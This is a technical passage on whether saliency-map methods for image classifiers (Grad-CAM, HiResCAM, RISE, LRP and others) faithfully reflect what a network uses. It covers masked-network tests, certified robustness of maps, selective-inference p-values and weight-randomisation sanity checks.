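5.5 · 1.693 · (1/576) · ‖m‖ ≈ 0.016 · ‖m‖

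The exact expectation is about 0.033 · ‖m‖, twice as large. Software rescales the map afterwards, so the absolute size matters little. Equally bright patches have the same expected value in both halves, so if the picture is equally bright everywhere, half of the expected mass falls where the linear layer cannot see.

The theorem covers only untrained networks, whose scores do not yet mean anything, and it gives an average over many of them. In any one network, a given cell of the unseen half has about an even chance of being blank. Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend the restriction to untrained networks by citing research on conditions under which networks stay close to their initial weights during training. They also point out that a single linear layer at the end has been the dominant design since ResNet. But ResNet averages each feature map before that layer, so it has no unseen cells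 at that depth and the theorem does not apply to it.

### A network trained without the bottom of the image

To test whether the problem persists after training, Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG-16. They removed the last max-pooling step, which leaves a final grid of 14 by 14 cells, and permanently set the first fully connected layer's weights for the bottom nine rows to zero. They then trained the network on ImageNet. Its top five classes included the correct one for 87.0% of the validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the zeroed weights, so it is a reasonably good classifier.

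The nine rows of cells that the classifier cannot use make up 64% of the grid, but the unseen region covers only the lowest 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24%. It is smaller because the receptive fields are large. At this depth, neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart, but each cell depends on an area 196 pixels wide. The lowest usable cells, in the fifth row, are centred between pixel rows 72 and 73. Their receptive fields reach 98 rows further down, to row 170, which leaves rows 171 to 224 unseen.

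The test images show two animals of the same class, one above the other, with the lower one in the unseen region. The two sets have 100 images each, one for each of 100 animal classes. For the first set, Taimeskhanov and colleagues joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. For the second, they used an image generator with prompts for one animal stacked on top of another, and cropped the results to fit. The lower animal makes the test hard because it activates the same feature maps as the upper one but cannot affect the score.

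They then made a map for the predicted class with each method and calculated

μ = 100 · ‖L in the unseen rows‖ / ‖L in the whole image‖

where ‖·‖ is again the square root of the sum of squares. The results include Opti-CAM, which searches for the feature-map weights that give the masked image the highest class score.

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
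| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

As a baseline, a uniformly bright map would get √(54/224) = 49.1%. Eigen-CAM does slightly worse because it calculates its weights from the feature maps alone, without information about which cells the classifier can use. The others do better than a uniform map, but all except HiResCAM put some of their mass in the unseen region. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM use forward passes instead of gradients, but they still have this problem because they apply one weight to a whole feature map. The gaps between them and Grad-CAM are small compared with the variation between images, which has a standard deviation of 13.4 for Grad-CAM on the first set.

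These figures are not shares of the mass. If a map had one constant brightness in the unseen rows and another in the rest of the image, a ratio of 22.7 would mean that the unseen rows were 41% as bright as the rest and held 12% of the mass. For a photograph with nothing of interest at the bottom, the share would probably be lower. However, the measure leaves out most of the cells that the classifier ignores. The sixth to tenth rows of cells also have zero weights, but they lie above pixel row 171, so the measure does not count values there as errors.

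### HiResCAM's guarantee and its scope

Draelos and Carin proved their guarantee for networks in which a single linear layer follows the last feature maps. There the gradient at each cell is the layer's weight w_k(p), so HiResCAM's value at cell p, before the ReLU, is exactly what the cell adds to the score:

c(p) = Σ_k w_k(p) A_k(p)

Setting all activations in that cell to zero lowers the score by c(p), whatever the other cells contain. A bright cell therefore raised the class score, and a cell whose weights are all zero is always dark. Grad-CAM replaces w_k(p) with its mean over the cells, so a cell's value no longer measures its contribution to the score.

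The guarantee covers only a cell's net contribution. If one feature map contributes +3 in a cell and another contributes −3, HiResCAM gives that cell a value of zero. The network still uses the cell, in the sense that changing either activation alone would change the score.

Draelos and Carin also measured how far each map was from the true contributions on photographs from PASCAL VOC, using two networks that end in one linear layer without pooling. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily zero for all 20 classes, because its formula is the one that gives the true contributions. Grad-CAM's average distance for a class ranged from 0.63 to 3.03. The two methods therefore differ in trained networks, but these distances don't measure how much of Grad-CAM's mass lay on cells with no effect. The difference could matter in medicine. For two lung findings on chest CT scans, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs,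 while Grad-CAM gave the impression that the network had used the heart and the body wall.

Draelos and Carin restrict the guarantee to the last convolutional layer of networks with one final linear layer. Two ReLUs are enough to break it elsewhere. Suppose that a cell with the value A = 4 is followed by

y = ReLU(A − 2) + ReLU(2 − A) = 2

The gradient is 1, so HiResCAM gives the cell a value of 4. But removing the cell by setting it to zero leaves the score at 2. If the 2 in the formula were a 3, the score would be 1 and removing the cell would raise it to 3, yet HiResCAM would still show the cell as evidence for the class.

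### What a zero gradient proves

VGG-16 has three fully connected layers, so the proof does not cover the masked network, where HiResCAM nevertheless put nothing in the unseen rows. A simpler argument explains this result. Suppose that the score stays the same whatever values a cell takes in the feature maps, with everything else held fixed. For any small change ε in one of the cell's activations,

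(y(A_k(p) + ε) − y(A_k(p))) / ε = 0 / ε = 0

so the gradient is zero in every feature map, and so is gradient times activation. The argument makes no assumption about the layers that follow, so HiResCAM leaves such a cell dark at any layer of any differentiable network.

The same applies to LayerCAM, which keeps only positive gradients, so a zero gradient stays zero. It also applies to SVD-Fusion CAM within each layer, because keeping only the strongest patterns of the gradient table amounts to multiplying every row by the same matrix, which leaves a row of zeros unchanged. It does not apply to Grad-CAM, which gives even a cell with zero gradient the mean gradient of the whole feature map.

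This fact is weaker than the guarantee for one linear layer. It rules out mass on cells that cannot affect the score, but it does not show that the values of the other cells are right. In the example with two ReLUs, the cell could affect the score, so this fact does not rule out its misleading value of 4.

A cell with zero gradient can still matter. Suppose a max-pooling window contains 5, 4, 1 and 0, and the score is the largest of them. Only the first cell has a nonzero gradient, so HiResCAM gives 5, 0, 0 and 0. Yet raising the second cell from 4 to 7 would raise the score to 7, and if the first cell were removed, the second would determine the score. The gradient formula that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive contains factors of 1 or 0 that indicate which cell held the maximum in each pooling window and which ReLUs were active. A different image can switch any of these factors from 0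 to 1.

### A dark cell above pixels that matter

The argument also applies to cells rather than pixels. In the masked network, HiResCAM's enlarged map is always blank from pixel row 89 down, which is 61% of the image. Interpolation fades the values to zero between the centre of the fifth row of cells, at pixel row 72.5, and the centre of the sixth, at 88.5. But only the pixels from row 171 down have no effect on the score. Rows 89 to 170, 37% of the image, can affect it through the cells above them, and HiResCAM never highlights them.

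They may affect it only weakly, because the edge of a receptive field usually has little influence. But if the influence on a cell falls off with distance as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 33 pixels, roughly 30% of the influence on the fifth row of cells comes from below pixel row 88. A dark area in a HiResCAM map is therefore poor evidence that the network ignored the pixels there.

Applying the method at the pixels would remove the mismatch, because gradient times pixel value is exactly zero for every unseen pixel. However, the map would again be speckled, like other pixel-gradient maps.

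### Why global average pooling removes the failure

Just before global average pooling, every cell of a feature map has the same gradient, so Grad-CAM's averaging changes nothing. Grad-CAM therefore gives the same map as HiResCAM at that layer, with the same guarantee. Every cell there is also connected to the score.

At earlier layers the gradient varies from cell to cell, so averaging it can again put mass on cells that have no effect. Pooling also does not help methods whose weights differ from the classifier's. For instance, Eigen-CAM can highlight a cell whose contribution to the class score is negative.

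### Grids of disconnected images

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, created unseen regions without training a new network. They arranged four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid and ran each one separately through the convolutional layers. They gave each photograph its own classification head, which pools only that photograph's cells, so its class score cannot depend on the other three. They call this test DiFull, for "fully disconnected".

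The photograph in the bottom right corner shows the same class as the one in the top left. A method that only detects features of the class will highlight both, although only the top-left one can affect the score. Rao and colleagues used photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, made 2,000 maps with each method, and measured the share of the positive mass inside the correct quarter. That share would be 25% for a uniform map and 50% for a map that highlighted only the two photographs of the class, equally.

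On VGG-11 and ResNet-18, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM all gave mass to the disconnected copy when they used the last convolutional layer, but LayerCAM did not. The ResNet-18 in the test pools over only one quarter of the grid, so the gradient is w_k divided by the number of cells in that quarter, and zero in the other three. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all four quarters and applies the resulting weight to the whole grid, so the disconnected copy can look as bright as the connected one. An ordinary ResNet-18 pools over the whole grid, so both copies would affect the score and the same map would be correct.

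The methods based on unaveraged gradients, including Integrated Gradients, were almost perfect, as the zero-gradient argument predicts. The small errors at deeper layers came from upsampling, which spreads some of a cell's value across the border between two photographs. This did no harm in the masked VGG-16, because the usable cells' receptive fields extend much further than the interpolation. Rao and colleagues also blurred pixel-level maps to remove speckle, which carried some mass across the borders too. Rescaling can also give mass to cells that have no effect. If the values before the ReLU are 4, 2, −3 and 0, subtracting the minimum turns them into 7, 5, 0 and 3, so the cell whose value was 0 becomes fairly bright. Applying the ReLU first avoids this.

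Occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures the change in the score, also worked well, because covering a disconnected photograph does not change the score. RISE worked poorly. It runs the network on many randomly masked copies of the image and gives each pixel the average score of the copies in which that pixel is visible. Suppose two pixels are each visible half of the time, independently, and the score is 1 when the first is visible and 0 otherwise. The first pixel gets 1. The second has no effect on the score, but it gets 0.5 because the first is visible in half of the copies that show the second.

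DiPart, a less artificial version of the test, runs the convolutional layers on the whole grid and separates only the classification heads. Cells near a border can then respond to the neighbouring photograph. The results were similar to those of DiFull, but the gradient methods scored lower at layers closer to the input, where receptive fields overlap more of the other photographs. Some of the mass they place on those photographs may be correct, because pixels across the border can now affect the classification head's output.

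Rao and colleagues extended the tests to deeper networks, including VGG-19 and ResNet-152, in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), and found the same pattern. They also added layer-wise relevance propagation, which gave almost nothing to the disconnected photographs. But they warn that this depends on how the network is written down. Take the score

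y = ReLU(z) + 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x)

with z = 4 and x = 1. The last two terms cancel, so x can never affect the score, and its gradient is zero. A propagation rule that counts only positive contributions sees 4 from z and 2 from the first copy of x. It divides the score of 4 in that proportion and gives x a relevance of 1.33. Guided backpropagation also fails here, because it discards the negative signal and returns 2 for x.

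A good map must pass all these tests, but passing is far from enough to show that a map is good. A blank map would pass, because it puts no mass in the unseen region. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot test whether a map distributes its mass correctly within the photograph that counts, because the correct distribution is unknown.

### Guarantees for other layers

In their HiResCAM paper, Draelos and Carin wrote that they knew of no gradient-based method that was consistently class-specific and guaranteed to highlight only the locations a network uses, for any architecture or layer. Work from 2025 and 2026 adds other kinds of guarantees but does not provide such a method.

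Exact Shapley values have the dummy property, which means that a player that never changes the payoff gets zero. In 2025, Cai derived HiResCAM from the Shapley value using a linear approximation. HiResCAM has the dummy property at any layer, but only for that approximation. In the example with y = ReLU(A − 2) + ReLU(2 − A), removing the cell doesn't change y, so the cell's exact Shapley value is 0, but the linear approximation gives 4.

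Integrated Gradients does better in this case when applied to feature maps. With zero feature maps as the reference, it gives the cell 0, which equals the difference between the two scores. A cell that cannot affect the score has zero gradient along the whole path, so it gets zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* emphasises that properties of this kind are theorems about a method and do not depend on the architecture. At any layer, therefore, Integrated Gradients attributions have the right total and put zero mass on unseen cells. How the method divides the total among the remaining cells still depends on the reference and the path.

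A guarantee from November 2026 concerns the prediction instead of the raw score. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, note that adding the same grid of numbers to every class's HiResCAM map leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If a cell contributes 5 to the raw score of every class, HiResCAM highlights it for each of them, although it has no influence on which class wins. They therefore subtract the HiResCAM map of each rival class j from that of class c:

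C_cj(p) = L_c(p) − L_j(p)

In a network with one final linear layer and no constants, these differences determine the probability of class c:

P_c = 1 / Σ_j exp(−Σ_p C_cj(p))

If C_cj(p) is zero for every rival j, cell p drops out of the formula and does not influence the prediction. Constants in the linear layer would add a fixed term to each exponent without changing this conclusion. The conclusion does not hold for the single map that Setpal and Liu obtain by averaging over all classes. A cell can be zero in that map and still affect the probabilities, because differences such as +2 and −2 cancel in the average.

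In ResNet-50, which Setpal and Liu use as an example, each cell in the last layer depends on an area of the image 483 pixels wide. The pixels under a cell with zero difference can therefore still affect the prediction through neighbouring cells. Setpal and Liu describe such a cell as a patch of the image that has no influence, which is too strong for this network. The guarantee also applies only to the last layer.

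Formal verification can give guarantees about the input pixels themselves, but it does not produce a heatmap. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) computes sets of pixels that are provably sufficient for a classification: as long as these pixels keep their values, no change to the others within a chosen range can alter the predicted class. A set is minimal if removing any one of its pixels makes it insufficient. Pixels outside a minimal set may still matter. Suppose the network outputs "seal" whenever the larger of two pixel values is above 0.5, and both are 1. Either pixel alone is then a minimal sufficient set, so the one left out is just as important as the one included. Pixels outside the set can also change the class score, because the guarantee covers only the predicted class.

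The same technique could in principle find unseen regions in ordinary networks by checking whether any change to a region can alter the predicted class. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), this check is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, although verification programs have improved rapidly.

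## Checking whether a map is stable and statistically significant

A saliency map can be unreliable even if it highlights only pixels that can affect the network's output. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can greatly alter the map without changing the predicted class. A map also has a brightest region for every image, even one of pure noise. Several methods offer guarantees against these problems, but none of them guarantees that the map highlights the right part of the image.

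### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing makes an unstable function stable by taking a vote over noisy copies of the input. For a classifier, one adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the network, repeats this many times and returns the most frequent class. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how much stability this gives the classifier.

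Suppose that one class wins a fraction p of the vote, and that someone then changes the image by a distance δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. This moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, the region where the network returns the class ends at a flat boundary at right angles to the move, and the class's share of the vote falls to

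Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. The share stays above one half, so the class keeps winning, as long as δ is smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.15 and p = 0.75, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.674 and R is 0.10. The argument doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so it holds for any architecture. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues obtained a classifier that is provably correct on 49% of the images under any change smaller than 0.5.

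### Certifying the label of each pixel

A saliency map has no classes to vote on. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, create them by ranking the pixels. The brightest K% get the label 1 and the others get 0. The map then has the same form as the output of a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, and *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) had already extended the vote to such networks. The method works as follows:

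1. Make 100 noisy copies of the image and compute a saliency map for each.
2. Label the pixels of each map with 1 or 0.
3. Certify a pixel's label if its probability under the noise is above a threshold τ, by default 0.75. Otherwise, abstain.

Every certified label stays the same for all changes to the image smaller than R = σ·Φ⁻¹(τ).

A hundred copies give only an estimate of each probability, so step 3 needs a statistical test for every pixel. With a 0.1% risk of error per test, about 50 of the 50,176 labels in a map could be wrong. The simplest remedy, a Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk among all the pixels. A pixel must then have the same label in at least 96 of the 100 copies to show that the label's probability is above 0.75. The small number of copies also explains why Anani and colleagues could certify nothing at τ = 0.95. Even a label that appears in all 100 copies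 fails the test, because a label with a probability of exactly 0.95 would appear in all of them 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6% of the time, which is more than the permitted 0.1%.

The default radius of 0.10 is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of this size spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour image alters each by less than a tenth of one brightness level out of 255. If only one value changes, it can change by about 26 levels. Shifting a photograph by one pixel usually changes it far more, so the certificate does not cover the shifts and rotations that Tětková and Hansen tested. The certificate also applies only to the vote over the noisy copies, not to the map of the clean image, which can have a different label at the same pixel.

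The amount of computation depends on the saliency method, because every noisy copy needs its own map. Grad-CAM takes 100 forward and backward passes per image. RISE, which averages over random masks, used 6,000 masks per map in these experiments, or 600,000 forward passes per image. Anani and colleagues therefore restricted their tests to 100 images.

### Stable maps that are wrong

Anani and colleagues compared 12 methods on four convolutional networks and a vision transformer. For maps made at the input pixels of a ResNet-18, they could certify the most labels with RISE, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation. They could certify almost no pixels with Integrated Gradients and the other gradient methods. Maps from the last layer were more stable for all methods.

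They also arranged four photographs of different classes in a grid and measured what share of the pixels certified as bright lay in the photograph of the chosen class. With K = 10%, CAM and Grad-CAM scored almost perfectly at the last layer, and RISE did so at both layers. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation had the most certified pixels at the last layer, but they localised no better than chance. Their maps there were almost constant patterns.

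Anani and colleagues attribute these patterns to max-pooling. However, the only max-pooling step in a ResNet-18 is near the input, and the gradient at the last layer does not pass through it. Global average pooling is a more likely cause, because it makes the gradient at the last layer independent of the image. A map that did not depend on the image would get a perfect score for stability.

In the DiFull test by Rao and colleagues, RISE assigned attribution to photographs that had no connection to the class score. Anani and colleagues recommend RISE and relevance propagation as the best compromise between stability, localisation and the effect of deleting certified pixels. However, their grid cannot reveal this error because it connects all four photographs to the classifier. A certificate would only confirm that the misplaced attribution stays where it is when the image changes slightly.

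### A bound for the whole map

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, had earlier given one number for the whole image. They average the map over noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r around the image, and compare the averages before and after a change by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps that are proportional to each other and −1 for exact opposites. The two balls overlap, so only samples outside the overlap can make the averages differ. If h is the original average, M the largest possible size of a single map, V_S the volume of one ball and V_U the volume that belongs to exactly one of the two, their theorem states that the similarity is at least

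T = ‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + M²·V_U²/V_S²)

For Integrated Gradients on ImageNet, they report values of T between 0.17 and 0.30, taking about 15 seconds per image with a ResNet-50. Even if these values are correct, such a bound permits large changes and does not show which pixels are affected. The pixel-level certificate is easier to use because it marks the pixels a user can rely on.

The theorem is also false as stated. Take an image with one pixel x and the score y = |x − 0.5|, which a ReLU network can compute. The gradient is −1 below 0.5 and 1 above. With r = 0.5, its average is 0.1 at x = 0.55 and −0.1 at x = 0.45, so the similarity is −1. The formula gives a lower bound of 0.1/√(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.45. It is correct for a shift at right angles to the original map, but the shift can also point in the opposite direction to the map. If the possible shift is at least as long as the map, there is no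 positive bound. This applies to the ImageNet figures, because in 150,528 dimensions the two balls hardly overlap at any of the tested radii.

Wang and Kong attacked maps of handwritten digits 200,000 times for each setting without finding a violation, so the smoothed maps may be fairly stable in practice. On an ordinary network for CIFAR-10, smoothing Integrated Gradients raised the rank correlation between the maps before and after an attack from 0.17 to 0.38. On three networks trained to resist attacks, smoothing slightly lowered the correlation.

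### A p-value for a bright region

A statistical test can check whether a highlighted region differs from its surroundings by more than noise would explain. This is difficult because the network selected the region using the same image. Suppose the region is brighter than its surroundings by 2 standard deviations of the noise in this difference. An ordinary two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.046, which is significant at the usual 0.05 level. But suppose the network highlights the region only when the difference is above 1.5 standard deviations. In pure noise, the difference is above 1.5 in 6.7% of cases and above 2 in 2.3%. The difference is therefore above 2 in 34% of the pure-noise cases in which the network highlights the region, so the correct p-value is 0.34.

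Selective inference makes this correction by considering only the noise that would have led to the same region. Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, applied it to regions where a CAM map exceeds a threshold. They assume that the image is an unknown signal s plus independent Gaussian noise with the same known variance at every pixel, and that a reference image has a signal s′ plus noise of the same kind. For a highlighted region M of |M| pixels, their null hypothesis is

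(1/|M|) Σ_{p in M} s(p) = (1/|M|) Σ_{p in M} s′(p)

The comparison is thus between the same region in two images. A stricter version of the hypothesis requires the two signals to agree at every pixel of M. The hypothesis of equal mean signal inside and outside the region comes from a companion paper, *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2023):

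(1/|M|) Σ_{p in M} s(p) = (1/(N − |M|)) Σ_{p outside M} s(p)

where N is here the number of pixels in the image.

To compute the p-value, both methods vary the tested difference z and keep everything else about the data fixed, so the data move along a straight line. In a network built from convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling, every value of the CAM map is a piecewise linear function of z. A program can therefore solve for the exact points at which a pixel enters or leaves the region, and collect all intervals of z that give the observed region. The p-value is the probability that a Gaussian variable restricted to these intervals is at least as far from zero as the observed difference. If the null hypothesis is true, this p-value falls below 0.05 exactly 5% of the time among images that lead to the same region.

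Searching the whole line takes a lot of computation. The companion paper reduces this by calculating, after each interval, the lowest and highest p-values still possible. Once both are on the same side of 0.05, the search can stop without affecting the decision.

Miwa and colleagues tested their method on images of pure noise, where it kept the false positive rate at the intended 5% and the uncorrected test did not. They also applied it to brain scans, using a healthy person's scan as the reference. The uncorrected p-value was 0.00 for both a scan with a tumour and a scan without one. The selective p-value was 0.00 for the scan with a tumour and 0.43 for the scan without.

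### Why significance does not show use

Both null hypotheses concern the brightness of the image, not the class score, and the network matters only because it selects the region. Suppose Grad-CAM highlights a dark animal on bright snow, in the image rows that the network trained by Taimeskhanov and colleagues does not use. The animal is darker than its surroundings, so the test can correctly reject equal means even though the animal had no effect on the score.

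The test can also miss a region that the network used. A fine black-and-white pattern on a grey background can have the same mean as the background, yet a network may recognise the object by this pattern. The null hypothesis of equal means is then true, so rejecting it would be a false positive.

Two areas of an ordinary photograph rarely have exactly the same mean signal, so the inside-outside hypothesis is usually false regardless of the network. With noise of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a region of 1,000 pixels, a difference in mean brightness of 0.003 is almost five standard errors. In the comparison of two brains, differences in anatomy or scanner settings can make the hypothesis false even when there is no tumour. A small p-value is most informative when the signal should be the same apart from the finding of interest and the noise variance is well known.

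Later work extends the correction to other networks. Attention maps in vision transformers are not piecewise linear, so Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer*, search the line with a grid whose spacing adapts to how quickly the map can change. They again test whether mean brightness is equal inside and outside the region. For a brain scan without a tumour, their p-value was 0.801, compared with 0.000 for the uncorrected test. *si4onnx* (2025) is a Python package that computes such p-values for regions from CAM, segmentation or anomaly detection. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) applies the idea to networks that work on graphs and conditions on the highlighted part of the graph. *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (September 2026)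 extends it to pathology and also corrects for choosing the reference from the data. These methods control false positives, but they still test the input rather than what the network used.

### How large relevance values can become

Another kind of guarantee limits the values in a map. In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) study layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score among units as it passes back through the layers. They mainly consider the β-rule, under which each unit distributes 1 + β times its relevance among its positive inputs and subtracts β times its relevance from its negative ones. If three inputs contribute 6, 2 and −4 to a unit with relevance 1, the rule with β = 1 gives them 1.5, 0.5 and −1, which still add up to 1.

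Starting from a total relevance of 1, the positive values after t layers add up to at most

2^(t−1) · (1 + β)^t

and there is a similar limit for the negative values. With β = 0, every value lies between 0 and 1. Neither limit depends on the size of the network's weights, whereas the usual limit for a gradient contains the product of the weight norms of all layers. The reason is that the rule uses only the proportions between contributions of the same sign, so doubling all of a unit's weights changes nothing.

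Binder and colleagues use these limits to bound the error when one averages maps over altered copies of an image, as SmoothGrad does with gradients. Hoeffding's inequality shows that an average of m independent values from a range of width w is within t of its expectation, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ w² · ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

For β = 0 the width is 1, so 185 copies are enough for an error of at most 0.1 at a given pixel with 95% probability. But the map's 50,176 pixel values add up to 1, so their average is only about 0.00002. Limiting the error to that size with the same probability would take more than four billion copies. For β = 1 and 50 layers, the upper limit on the width is about 10³⁰. The theorem is therefore far too weak to be used for choosing how many copies to average.

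In experiments on 1,000 ImageNet images, Binder and colleagues averaged the maps from two separate sets of altered copies of each image and measured the distance between the two averages. With 25 noisy copies on a ResNet-50, the median distance for the squared gradient was 447 times that for relevance propagation with β = 0. Most of this ratio came from the scale of the maps, since dividing every value by 100 also divides the distance by 100. After they rescaled the averages to equal length, which the theorem does not cover, the ratio was 2.2 for β = 0 and 1.0 for β = 1. Relevance maps with β = 0 do seem to settle somewhat faster, but by a factor much smaller than 447.

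They also prove limits for a second rule, which gives positive contributions extra weight equal to γ times their size. These limits require that the negative contributions to a unit be less than √γ times the positive ones. Binder and colleagues did not check this condition in their experiments.

### Why adversarial training makes gradient maps sparse

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist attacks by altering each training image, within a fixed limit, in the way that most increases the error. The gradient maps of such networks have long looked cleaner, with most values close to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, October 2026) presents a theory of this effect.

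For example, the gradient of a linear score y = w·x + b is its weight vector w. If an attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε, the score can move by at most ε·Σ|w_i|, so training against the attack penalises the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose two weights must satisfy 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 to classify the data well. The absolute sum is 1 for (1, 0) and 1.2 for (0.8, 0.4), so the penalty is smaller for the choice with a zero. If the limit instead applies to the square root of the sum of squared changes, the penalty is the length of the weight vector. This is 1 for the first choice and 0.89 for the second, so the choice with a zero no longer has the smaller penalty.

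Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. They let the number of training images and hidden units grow while the attack budget ε and the penalty λ on large weights shrink to zero at matching rates. For example, with n images and n hidden units, both ε and λ can be n^(−1/3). The trained networks then have a subsequence that converges to a classifier f with the lowest achievable expected loss. Among all such classifiers, it minimises

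average of Σ_i |∂f/∂x_i| over the data + α · complexity of f

where α is the limit of λ/ε, and the complexity measures how large the weights of a network computing f must be. The theorem requires, among other conditions, a data distribution with positive density everywhere in the domain and training that comes very close to the best possible solution. Its objective matches ordinary adversarial training only for particular loss functions.

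The theorem shows that the average gradient sum is small, but not that many gradients are zero. Lunk and colleagues infer sparsity because such penalties are known to tend to produce it. Their experiments support this inference for deeper networks. In ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, adversarial training lowered the gradient sum and increased the share of gradient values below a fixed threshold. Shrinking all gradients equally would also increase that share, so Hoyer sparsity is better evidence because it does not depend on scale. Hoyer sparsity also rose with the attack budget. As the theory predicts, it did not rise with stronger weight penalties or with attacks limited by the sum of squares.

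Adversarial training changes which pixels the score depends on, so the sparser, clean gradient map of the retrained network does not explain the original network's decisions. The retraining also usually reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Sparsity does not show that the remaining bright pixels lie on the object, because a network that relies on a small watermark can also have a very sparse map.

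## Checking that a map depends on the trained network

Some saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which can outline a bird in a photograph without any network. Such a map can be clean and stable and still contain nothing that the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed destroying what a network has learned and checking whether the map changes.

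### Randomising the weights

Their main test works as follows:

1. Make a saliency map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and make the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. At each step, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

A variant randomises a single layer and leaves the others trained. Adebayo and colleagues applied both versions to an Inception-v3 trained on ImageNet and to small networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals during the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also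 failed. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these two guided methods cannot help find faults in a network.

For Integrated Gradients and for gradient times pixel value, the result depended on whether the signs were kept. The outline of the bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure. By the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures window by window and is 1 if they are identical, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

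### Randomising the labels

A second test compares the maps of a normally trained network with those of a network trained on the same images with shuffled labels. Training on the shuffled labels continues until the network gets more than 95% of them right. It can only do this by memorising them, and on new images it is no better than chance. If a map of a CT scan stayed the same after training on shuffled diagnoses, it could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

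The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed considerably in this test, and Grad-CAM's maps broke up into more separate pieces. Guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit. Integrated Gradients maps changed mainly in sign, and the digit remained easy to see. But a visible digit is not necessarily an error. The background is always black, so a network that has memorised shuffled labels must still use the digits' pixels to tell the pictures apart.

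### What shows up without training

Random filters can produce outlines by themselves. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network with one filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which neighbouring positions have an active ReLU. This pattern, and therefore the gradient, is constant in a uniform area and changes at an edge.

For example, take a filter with the arbitrary weights 2, 1 and −4, and a row of pixels with the values 3, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1. In the two flat stretches the filter's response is −3 or −1, so the ReLU is off. Only the two positions next to the step are active, with responses of 5 and 3. The gradient of the score is

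0, 0, 2, 3, −3, −4, 0, 0

which marks the edge, although no training has taken place.

Multiplying the gradient by the image adds the image's content to the map. For handwritten digits on a background of zeros, the product is zero across the background whatever the weights are, so the shape of the digit always appears. The same holds for Integrated Gradients with a black reference image.

The design of a network can also concentrate the map on the object. *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) adds a fixed rule to each layer, modelled on the Game of Life, in which cells switch on or off according to their neighbours. The rule adjusts each unit's output according to the average activity of the eight neighbouring positions in the layer's input, and it responds mainly to averages near 3/8 and 5/8. Cohen and Gilmore report that the saliency maps of their trained networks highlight the object rather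 than the background. Part of this effect should need no training. In the first layer of their digit networks, the rule is applied directly to the image, and the average in the black background is 0, far from both values. Small changes to background pixels therefore hardly affect the rule's output, so the part of the gradient that passes through the rule should be concentrated around the digit.

### Why noisy maps pass

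*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports conflicting results from two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation do badly in the weight test. But they clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients in a test that blurs the patches a map ranks highest and measures how far the network's output falls.

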